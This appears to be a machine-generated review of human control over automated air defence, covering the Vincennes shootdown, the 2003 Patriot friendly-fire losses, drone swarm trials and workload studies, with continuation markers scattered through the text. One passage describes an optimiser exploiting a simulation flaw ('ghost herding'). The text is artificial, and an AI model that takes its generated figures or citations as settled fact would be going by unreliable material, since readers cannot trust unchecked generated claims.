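Everyone on the airliner died. Captain Will Rogers had first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, while books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

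### The wrong code and the wrong altitude

Mode II transponder codes are military, but any aircraft can send a Mode III code. The airliner sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout, and the Aegis computers recorded no other code from it. But one operator saw a Mode II code, 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

He saw it on a separate indicator that queried a patch of sky he had to set by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still querying the airport after the airliner had flown on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fusion software can make the same kind of matching error, attaching a genuine report to the wrong track.

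The crew had a chance to catch the error. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, the time zones were confusing, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Another officer said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

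Aegis also measured the altitude correctly. Operators' consoles displayed it as a number, but the large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not show it in real time. When the aircraft was about 28 kilometres away, the crew member who coordinated track information began calling out that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting, although the altitude on his own console was rising. Fogarty suggested that the crew member might have misread range as altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suspected "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress settles on a story and unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

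Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, though perhaps not independently. The air defence officer passed it to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the mistake in the first official account, saying that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

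The time-budget example assumed that an operator spends 8 seconds looking at the right data. The officers on the Vincennes had more than 3 minutes to assess one approaching aircraft, and a glance at the readout would have shown that it was climbing. They were short of attention more than time. Requiring a second approval did not prevent the mistake either. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data link and relied on the ship's mistaken identification.

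The crew's recent experience was also misleading. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners, yet more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. Crews challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the challenges overstated how common military aircraft were. But the weekly traffic included many high-flying airliners that nobody would have mistaken for a fighter. A sensible prior probability that a low aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas during a gunfight was military lay somewhere between what the challenges and the weekly traffic suggested, and would have been hard to estimate.

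Senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and Crist thought that the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that accurate reports would have changed the outcome. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that without the F-14 report the crew would probably have treated an "assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. If Crowe was right, the label given in the first minute mattered more than the misread altitude. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but it was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

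### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Some later accounts oversimplify the crew's error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the claim, citing the CSET study, and adds that the crew rejected the system's output. It uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do, which means rejecting a machine's recommendation more than its accuracy warrants.

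The Department of Defense investigation supports the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as "ascending", but not that it identified it as "civilian". Aegis had the aircraft's position, speed and steady climb, and a transponder code that an airliner would send. That code was weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People labelled the aircraft, first as "unknown-assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

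So the crew had no recommendation to reject. They had correct measurements, from which they still had to infer what the aircraft was, and they believed what a colleague said over what the measurements showed. The air defence officer told the investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The crew failed to consult a machine, which is little evidence of how they would have treated an explicit message that the aircraft was civilian.

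### Two allied jets in 2003

With Patriot, the software itself made the wrong classification. Patriot can engage targets semi-automatically, with a human in the loop, or automatically, with a human on the loop. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the 2003 losses. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft it must not shoot down.

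The first aircraft lost, during the invasion of Iraq, was a British Tornado. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

Accounts differ on how much a person contributed to the shot. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation and the speed of the automated action were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. But Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley writes that the battery in the second incident was in automatic mode, so Kahn and colleagues' description would have to apply to the Tornado incident. If it does, a human in the loop approved the engagement.

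After that loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could be fired until someone made a launcher ready. A battery then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order in effect gave permission to fire. An interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, and its seeker found a US Navy F-18.

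The two incidents killed three aircrew. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, since their screens had shown a missile.

Neither Hawley's account nor the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, gives the number of seconds either crew had to decide. A 2002 Army manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, describes the time for decisions about ballistic missiles as "very limited". A general who asked for help after the losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

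### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it. Over the following years the Army shortened operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews learned to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of which mode is selected.

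The crews also came to trust Patriot easily, because an operator could watch thousands of friendly aircraft pass without seeing a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, nine real missiles and two allied jets, so 18 per cent of its engagements were wrong. An operator deciding whether to let a launch go ahead needs to know the 18 per cent figure, but would expect from daily experience an error rate closer to one in 20,000.

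Even at that error rate, firing on every alarm is better than never firing, by the firing rule given earlier, as long as losing a jet is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Commanders feared that the missiles carried chemical warheads, which would make letting one through worse. A crew that could recognise some of the false alarms would do better than one following either policy, but the training neglected that skill.

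The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and found causes for the friendly-fire incidents besides the crews' actions. The electronic "friend or foe" system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links between Patriot, the Navy's ships and radar aircraft were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

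### Correct data ignored, wrong data accepted

More trust in the machine on the Vincennes and less among the Patriot crews would not have addressed every error. The Vincennes crew had correct data that they did not use, but they also believed an instrument too readily when they accepted the Mode II code. Although the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, the director in the F-18 case had not fully accepted the false missile track. He wanted to be ready while he decided, and he misunderstood, or forgot in the rush, what the mode would do with his order.

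In both cases, nobody compared the alarming report with an independent source. More scepticism would have helped the Vincennes crew because they could have checked the altitude readout. A Patriot battery often had no independent source, because the "friend or foe" system was unreliable and the links to other radars were poor. A sceptical Patriot operator might only have been able to hold fire, at the risk of letting a missile through. Experiments on automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, usually give participants some information of their own to weigh against the advice, whereas Patriot operators often had none.

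### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also asked for exercises in which some of the incoming drones imitated airliners, and for a stronger air defence position in the ship's control room. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy's later research programme on decisions under stress found that the interface and confirmation bias had contributed to the error.

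The first response in 2003 was to bar Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from the Air Force, which had operational control of them. As Hawley points out, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that authorisation, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the requirement would have done. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

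The Army later added oversight to the decision chain and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It now teaches operators to question the system's classifications and shows them how. But it did not lengthen the training much, and crews still move on before they become truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continued in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire brought down three more jets over Kuwait in March 2026.

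### Is human control a formality?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), see such failures as part of a longer trend. They argue that decades of automated air defence have left operators with only nominal control over individual engagements. A person still sits at the console and may press the button, but has too little time, information or understanding of the software to question what it proposes. Over time, armed forces come to accept this arrangement as adequate human control.

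Hawley's experience supports much of this. He writes that American policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but that nobody has clearly defined it and developers are content to claim it when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He also thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are bad at staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

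The CSET comparison suggests instead that how much control operators have depends on doctrine, training and the choice of mode, all of which an organisation can change. Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation, from manual identification to automatic fire, but the Navy and the Army used them differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when the system is in an automatic mode, and Navy training stresses their responsibility and the ways equipment can fail. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

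The comparison shows that the services made different choices, but it is weak evidence about the effects of those choices. It rests on two systems and a few accidents fifteen years apart. Patriot was also defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement than an airliner does. The Navy shot down Flight 655 despite its preference for human judgement, and Kahn and colleagues accept that either approach can end in disaster.

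The dispute is largely about whether better preparation would make an operator's veto effective. The errors in later Patriot tests favour Bode and Watts, because the Army had already changed its training by then. But the Army never adopted the longer and harder training that Hawley wanted, so those tests do not show what a well-prepared crew could do. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job.

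Others look for the cause earlier, in how the systems were built. *Hands on the Trigger*, a 2026 report from the policy group ARI, holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including those of 1988 and 2003, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. One example is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long. The transponder indicator on the Vincennes also fits this explanation well. Training could have reminded the operator to move the setting by hand, but this would have been unnecessary if the indicator had been designed to follow the selected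 aircraft.

Hawley thinks that Patriot needs a high level of automation against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, and that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn when to trust the system by practising on hard cases in which it is sometimes wrong.

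## Swarm against swarm: live trials and simulations

The Aegis and Patriot crews misjudged one track at a time. Live drone trials come closer to a massed attack because dozens of aircraft can fly at once, with simulated weapons or as uncrewed targets. The US military has held several since 2017. Computer simulations of ground combat, not these trials, are the source of the widely repeated claim that waiting for human approval loses fights.

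### Ten drones against eight

In February 2017, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew two swarms against each other over Camp Roberts, a National Guard base. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* dates the flights to 9 February, while a photo caption by Chagoya in *NPS, Academic Partners Take to the Skies in First-Ever UAV Swarm Dogfight* gives 16 February. Each team launched ten small foam-winged aircraft, but two aircraft had technical problems, so ten flew against eight.

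All the aircraft were physically identical, and each team wrote its own software for coordinating them. The teams flew three sorties to compare algorithms. None of the aircraft could shoot, so a computer on the ground calculated when one would have been in a position to attack another.

People could send high-level commands or a message to engage, and the software handled everything else. Safety pilots stood by to take over any aircraft, but nobody had to approve individual shots. Neither institution named a winner. Kevin Jones, who coordinated the school's launches, told Chagoya the main lesson was that outside developers could now write swarm behaviours and load them onto the school's aircraft.

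Every aircraft received the GPS positions of all the others through a shared feed. This was sensible for a first test of tactics, but it meant the aircraft did not have to distinguish hostile drones from friendly ones or birds, which is the task where an operator has most to contribute.

### The service academies' challenge

In April 2017, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a larger contest at Camp Roberts. Student teams from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies played a version of capture the flag, described in DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017). The teams flew in a cube of airspace 500 metres on each side. Each team could fly up to 25 drones at once, a mix of fixed-wing aircraft and quadcopters, in each of two 30-minute rounds.

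Teams could score by "tagging" an enemy drone with a simulated weapon, landing a drone on the enemy's flag (a large inflatable target on the ground), or launching drones quickly and keeping them in the air. The figures in each row of the table follow the order of the teams.

| Match | Points | Drones competing | Air-to-air tags | Landings on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force v. Army, 23 April | 58–30 | 20 v. 20 | 13 and 6 | 0 and 1 |
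| Navy v. Army, 24 April | 70–37 | 20 v. 25 | 16 and 8 | 5 and 3 |
| Navy v. Air Force, 25 April | 86–81 | 25 v. 25 | 19 and 18 | 6 and 4 |

The Navy won the tournament, beating a larger swarm in its first match. The Air Force and the Army each fielded 20 drones, and DARPA attributes the Air Force's win to how quickly it launched its drones. Because teams earned points for launching as well as fighting, the scores are a poor measure of how well either side's software performed in the fighting.

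Teams could send commands and change tactics during a match, but both found this harder in the final, when the experimental network reached its limits with 60 aircraft in the air, including reserves. The drones' software handled individual engagements, as it had at Camp Roberts in February.

An operator who took 8 seconds to approve each shot could have kept up with the Navy's average rate of tags in the final. The Navy made 19 tags, which would be one every 95 seconds even if they all came in a single 30-minute round. But tags probably came in bursts, and shots that missed would have needed approval too. In a dogfight, a drone may also hold a firing position for only a second or two, so an operator would have to approve the target in advance.

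Launching each aircraft took longer than approving a target would have. According to Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, crews could spend no more than about 30 seconds on each aircraft to get them all into the air. At that rate, a single launcher would launch only three interceptors during the 100-second raid in the time-budget example, while an operator could approve ten. These were converted hobby aircraft, and a purpose-built launcher could be much faster, but a defence gains nothing by approving targets faster than it can launch interceptors.

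The students could use "Greedy Shooter", a tactic in which each drone chases the nearest enemy without coordinating with its teammates. Kevin DeMarco, who led the development of the simulator, told Georgia Tech that the tactic succeeded half the time in simulation. Its weakness is that several drones may chase the same enemy. If twenty defenders each picked one of twenty attackers at random, about seven attackers would be left unchased. In a more elaborate algorithm, the drones negotiated which target each would take. This relied on shared information, and in the challenge every drone had the positions of all the others. DeMarco's group was still studying how much of that information a swarm could lose before the negotiation stopped being worthwhile.

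### Fifty drones over Yuma

In June 2024, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the Pentagon's counter-drone office held a demonstration that was much closer to real air defence. Eight companies brought nine systems. Up to 50 drones at a time converged on a defended area from all directions, according to Army Times' *DOD event challenges industry to down largest drone swarms to date* (2024). The drones ranged from under 20 pounds to jets and propeller aircraft of up to 1,300 pounds. A third party flew them, and the companies did not know the scenarios in advance.

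The defenders used guided rockets, interceptor drones, machine guns and jammers. Colonel Michael Parent, who oversaw acquisitions for the office, said that no single weapon could defeat such an attack. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* treats processing sensor data and assigning targets as equal in importance to firepower. Parent said that a defence should avoid engaging one target several times while others get through, the same difficulty as with Greedy Shooter, and that it also had to pick out the most dangerous drones first.

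Parent called the demonstration very successful and said the systems were better than those at earlier events. Lacdan (2024) adds in *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* that they were faster and better at recognising threats. But the office declined to publish how many drones each system stopped and sent its data to military commands and the companies.

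It also published nothing about what the operators did. Army Times, Breaking Defense and Lacdan do not report how many people ran each system, whether they approved targets one at a time, or how long they took. Those details would be useful because individual approval looks difficult on this scale. One operator taking 8 seconds per approval would need 400 seconds to approve 50 engagements. If the last interceptor then flew for 20 seconds, the defence would have to detect drones flying at 50 metres per second when they were still 21 kilometres away.

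### The "human speed" claim

People who argue that requiring human approval loses fights usually cite the DARPA and Army programme SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit). Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020) reported on it from an Army conference where journalists had agreed not to name the speakers. One panellist said that soldiers in charge of simulated swarms "constantly want to interrupt them". He said, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose," and that sending a picture to a person and waiting for a decision takes "an eternity at machine speed".

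DARPA's *SESU* describes a ground force of about 200 to 300 soldiers with many cheap autonomous aircraft and vehicles. The force's job was to damage or delay a much stronger enemy, including the enemy's defences for keeping other forces out of an area. SESU therefore did not model an air defence unit, and its simulated robots had more in common with the drones attacking an air defence site than with the people defending it.

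The claim also became stronger in the retelling. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* says that interruptions slowed the unit "enough to make them lose against companies with less human involvement". In the Breaking Defense remarks, the panellist described soldiers' behaviour and warned about what would happen, but did not compare the results of different units.

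Neither article gives a score, number of battles, share of wins, decision time or count of wrong targets, and DARPA's page for the completed programme has no results. People who took part may have seen simulated battles lost because of human involvement, but outsiders cannot tell how often or by how much.

The panellist's observation also supports his warning only indirectly, because it concerns soldiers interrupting a swarm, while the warning is about approving targets. Interrupting a swarm that is already carrying out a plan can disrupt everything the drones are doing together. Approving or rejecting a target proposed by the software is a smaller intervention, and the software can prepare for either answer.

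The simulation was also far simpler than a real battlefield. Breaking Defense notes that the AI could recognise targets and act on them in the simulation, but could not yet do so reliably in real conditions. If the simulated software never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, a person who checks its targets has no mistakes to catch, so approval adds delay without any benefit because of how the simulation was built.

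The panellist and Breaking Defense give three reasons to expect human involvement to reduce performance: it takes time, it depends on a data link, and it limits the AI to tactics that people can think of. All three can apply to air defence, but to very different degrees.

### What delay costs

In a fight between two armed swarms, a short delay can put one side at a serious disadvantage. Suppose two swarms of 20 drones meet, and each surviving drone destroys enemy drones at an average rate of one every 100 seconds. If both sides start shooting at once, they are evenly matched. If one side waits 8 seconds for approval, it loses an average of 1.6 drones (20 × 8 / 100) before it fires, leaving it with 18.4 against 20.

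Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers then stays constant. Here the difference is 20² − 18.4², or about 61, so when the slower side has no drones left, the faster side still has √61, or about 8. The slower side lost fewer than two drones directly to the delay, but this turned an even match into a clear defeat because each early loss also reduces its return fire.

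In most air defence, by contrast, the attacking drones fly at their targets and do not shoot at the defence on the way. If only 5 drones came in the time-budget example, one operator would finish approving after 40 seconds, well before the cut-off at second 80, and the delay would let no drones through. With 20 drones, 10 get through. Delay becomes very harmful only past a certain limit, so an average slowdown is little help in judging the harm unless one also knows the number of drones and how far away the defence detects them.

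Borghoff and colleagues found such a limit, between 10 and 20 seconds, with their single intruder. Even with instant approval, their system responded about 12 seconds after a sensor first detected the intruder. It spent almost all of that time waiting for the intruder to come within range of enough sensors. A person who started studying the track during those seconds might add little or no delay, but the simulation cannot show whether people would manage this.

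When the attackers do shoot back, the defence may be able to make up for slower firing with more drones. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated battles between a swarm attacking a valuable site and a swarm defending it. They varied the number of drones, the range of their weapons and their rate of fire, and fitted a formula to the outcomes. Their rule for how many defenders are needed can be written as

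defenders needed ≈ 2 × A × (number of attackers) × (attackers' rate of fire / defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

where A depends on the two sides' weapon ranges and is about 0.83 if they are equal. Against 50 attackers with identical weapons, the defence needs about 83 drones. If human approval halved the defenders' rate of fire, the last factor would rise from 1 to about 1.5, and the defence would need about 125.

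Clark and colleagues did not model an operator, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect of delay. It also assumes that approval slows every drone equally throughout the fight, when a single approval might release the whole swarm after a short wait. But in this model, about 42 extra drones would make up for halving the rate of fire, and a commander could weigh that requirement against the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

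### When the data link fails

The panellist's second concern was that a robot which needs a person's permission to act cannot act when it loses contact with that person. Breaking Defense adds that an informed decision requires at least one clear picture of the target, and often video. Sending these takes a fast, steady connection, which an enemy will try to jam.

Jamming the link to the operator is a serious problem for a robot operating far ahead of its unit. In air defence, though, the operator may sit close to the radar, camera and launcher and be connected to them by cable. The picture can come from a camera on the ground rather than from the interceptor. If the operator approves the target before launch, an interceptor that can then guide itself needs no further permission, even if it is jammed in flight.

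The danger is greater when a battery needs approval from a distant headquarters, because a poor link can leave it waiting while the drones arrive. Some Patriot batteries in 2003 had very poor links to other units. Giving the authority to someone at the battery removes the dependence on that link, but that person has a narrower picture of the airspace.

A swarm without a human operator would still depend on its network. At Camp Roberts, the drones relied on GPS and shared information to locate their opponents, and the academies' network reached its limits while carrying data for software-controlled swarms. Drones also have to exchange messages to allocate tasks, so a jammer that blocks an operator's approval may also stop them from assigning targets among themselves.

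If the link between operator and weapon fails when a human must approve each shot (in the loop), the weapon holds fire and hostile drones may get through. When the human supervises with a veto (on the loop), the weapon can keep firing after the link fails, but the operator can no longer stop it. Which failure is worse depends mostly on whether friendly aircraft are nearby, so a commander could set different defaults for different parts of the sky.

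The Pentagon recognised the importance of jamming after the Yuma demonstration. An Army spokesperson told Janes in July 2024 that the next one would look for counter-drone technologies that work amid heavy electronic warfare.

### Tactics nobody would think of

Breaking Defense also argues that people who direct every move will limit an AI to tactics they already know. Programs trained over millions of games have found strong moves in chess, Go and StarCraft that surprised expert players. One scientist at the conference objected to requiring that people be able to follow the AI's reasoning, calling the requirement "a huge, huge limit on AI".

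Movement can decide a battle between swarms. In one of Clark and colleagues' simulations, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons and flying ability. The defenders flew straight at the middle of the attacking swarm, while the attackers steered around any defender that came close. The attackers got past, forcing the defenders to turn and chase them, and then destroyed every defender and finally the site. The two sides differed only in that the attackers avoided the defenders, and the researchers say it would have been hard to predict how much this mattered.

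Human approval need not prevent such tactics, because an operator can confirm that an object is hostile and leave the interceptor's route to the software. The operator needs to understand why the software considers the object hostile, but not why the interceptor makes each turn. Approval interferes more if the operator must also approve which interceptor goes after which drone, since an unusual allocation may look like a mistake.

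Evidence is mixed on whether elaborate tactics help air defence. Palmas's trained program beat a simple rule, but Pandey and Muniraj's more complicated rankings made no detectable difference. DeMarco told Georgia Tech that the old approach of two aircraft working as a pair had advantages over more complicated algorithms, and that many drones following simple rules "can make swarms look more intelligent than they actually are".

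Some surprising tactics also work only because the simulation is wrong.

### Destroyed drones that keep fighting

Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, studied a site under attack by armed drones that steer away from nearby defenders. Defenders can therefore protect the site by shooting attackers or herding them off course. A program searches for the flight paths that give the site the best chance of survival.

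Drones are lost at random during the fight, which makes the search very difficult. One shortcut is to give each drone a probability of having survived so far, while keeping all the drones in the equations of motion. A defender that has almost certainly been destroyed then has almost no firepower in the model, but the attackers still swerve to avoid it. The search program exploited this by placing defenders where they would keep diverting attackers after being destroyed. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding".

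They compared this shortcut with two alternatives. In one, a defender's effect on the attackers' movement fades as its probability of survival falls. In the other, the defender has its full effect until that probability falls to 50 per cent, and is then removed from the fight. The table shows how many defenders are needed under each model to be almost certain of protecting the site against 50 attackers.

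| Treatment of destroyed defenders | Attackers' weapons have 10% more range | Defenders' weapons have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| They keep diverting attackers | 21 | 21 |
| Their influence fades | about 52 | 37 |
| They drop out at 50% | about 65 | 30 |

A planner using the shortcut would send 21 defenders, while the other models give 52 or 65. The shortcut also gives the same answer whichever side has the longer range, which suggests an error, because better weapons should reduce the number of defenders needed.

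To test the models, the researchers ran 200 simulations with fixed flight paths in which drones disappeared once they were destroyed. They did this for four cases, two with too few defenders and two with enough. Both alternative models agreed well with the simulations on whether the site survived. The shortcut predicted that the site would survive in all four cases, including the two in which it was destroyed.

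The two alternatives still differ by 7 to 13 drones, and neither always gives the more cautious estimate. Walton and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as real force requirements until experiments have established how drones move, react and are destroyed. The same caution applies to Clark and colleagues' formula, which describes one set of movement rules and weapons.

Ghost herding is relevant to the argument about surprising tactics because an optimiser found an unexpected solution that looked excellent but would have failed in the field. A person who rejected it as odd would have been right. Breaking Defense concedes that most of the strange tactics an AI tries do not work, but a simulation can eliminate only those that fail under its own rules.

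The live flights had a similar problem, because software decided when a shot would have hit. Walton and colleagues point out that an experiment that uses a formula to declare real vehicles destroyed still tests the formula rather than actual losses. In its account of the academies' challenge, DARPA does not specify whether a tagged drone had to leave the match. If tagged drones could stay, they might still have distracted opponents or landed on the flag.

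The rule for judging hits can also favour particular tactics. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) describes a simulation that can advance in steps of up to one second to save computing time. Two drones flying towards each other at 50 metres per second each would close 100 metres in a one-second step, so they could pass without the program recording them as close together. The simulation therefore enlarges the interception radius when the two drones fly in similar directions at similar speeds, which makes hits from behind easier to score. The paper justifies this on the ground that real interceptors often approach from behind, but training software under this rule would further favour tail chases, even when a head-on interception would save time.

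A simulation that says human approval loses should therefore come with its rules for losses and hits, and SESU's are not public.

### Pressure to remove the human

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to how armed forces might use the SESU results. According to Smithsonian magazine, he told New Scientist that arrangements such as a human on the loop "will evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war" and that armed forces would then go straight to full autonomy if they could. He favoured strict legal limits that would allow full autonomy only in a few kinds of large-scale system and ban it in anti-personnel weapons.

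Russell and the panellist largely agree that if one side's weapons fire without waiting for approval, the other side has a reason to do the same. They disagree about the response. The panellist thought an AI "will have to be let go" at some point, while Russell wanted law to hold back a change that military competition would otherwise force. Russell's argument would still stand if SESU had shown a large advantage for autonomy, since a larger advantage would put more pressure on each side to stop waiting for approval.

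Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, offered a precedent in Smithsonian magazine. The United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, then adopted it against Japan after Pearl Harbor. Armed forces can also tighten restrictions, as commanders did with Patriot after the friendly-fire losses of 2003. Whether a force loosens or tightens them may depend on whether it most recently lost people to the enemy or to its own weapons.

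Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, made a related objection when the US Air Force tested AI software on a U-2 spy plane. He told Fortune (2020) that moving at "machine speed" makes any human oversight meaningless. That is true if a person must follow each step of the software's calculations. It is less clearly true for a drone that takes 100 seconds to arrive, because the software can finish calculating almost at once and leave the operator the remaining time.

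At the SESU conference, a senior Army scientist compared military AI to the computer that controls fuel injection in a car. He said he did not want to take part in those decisions and must not be allowed to. The comparison works well for steering an interceptor or combining radar reports, where people are too slow to help, but poorly for identification, because precise timing does not establish whose aircraft a missile battery has detected.

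### Trials in 2025 and 2026

No public trial from 2025 or 2026 compares different levels of human approval in defence against a drone swarm. Several exercises could have done so. Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026) describes a September 2025 exercise in which US special forces attacked a Florida airfield with drones, imitating Ukraine's "Spiderweb" strike on Russia, while counter-drone troops defended it. NATO's communications agency, NCIA (2026), says the alliance's August 2026 exercise in Latvia was meant to train operators, check that systems worked together and test ways of suppressing drones.

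The closest design is CURTAIN CALL, a low-cost defensive swarm that US Africa Command tested in California in April and May 2026. Cameras and other sensors alert an operator, who can then launch a "curtain" of interceptor drones. DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* reports that the team compared an attack by one drone with a coordinated attack by several, and that the system responded faster than in earlier tests. The operator's role stayed the same, so the improvement does not show how much that role slows the response. The design does show one way to keep a person in the decision without requiring approval for each drone, because one order launches the whole curtain.

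Better data may exist inside governments. A US Army assessment in Germany in 2026 was the first to use common counter-drone test standards. The US Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* describes combining instrument readings with operator feedback and sharing the performance data among the services and other agencies. Common standards would let analysts compare a system that needs individual approval with one that allows a veto, if the tests record which arrangement the operators used. More has been published about people and AI from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, but they compare decisions made with and without software help, not levels of approval.

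For a direct comparison, researchers would run the same raids with individual approval, group approval, a veto and full automation. Some of the aircraft would have to be friendly, since otherwise approval could only slow the defence down. Mistaken engagements should be rare, so the comparison would need many raids. To show with the usual statistical confidence that individual approval reduces the share of raids with friendly losses from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, researchers would need about 280 raids under each arrangement, whereas the academies' challenge had three matches.

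Nobody is likely to fly that many live raids, but real operators could work through simulated ones. Borghoff and colleagues plan to replace their scripted supervisor with a console where people make the decisions, and to measure their decision times and workload.

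## How many drones one operator can follow: workload studies

Workload is the mental demand a task places on an operator. The operator in the time-budget example takes 8 seconds for every approval, but a real operator might slow down as tracks accumulate, or keep the same pace and make more mistakes. Most research on how many drones one operator can follow has looked at people who monitor or command friendly drones, and only some of it applies to air defence.

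### Questionnaires, response times and bodily signals

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings, which can hide which of them changed. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), steering a group of robots by direct remote control received an average rating of 11.87 on a 21-point scale, compared with 9.66 for a more automated method. The paper suggests that automation may mainly have reduced mental demand and effort, and left time pressure about the same because both methods had the same time limits. An air defence operator might likewise report a lower average workload with a better console and still run out of time.

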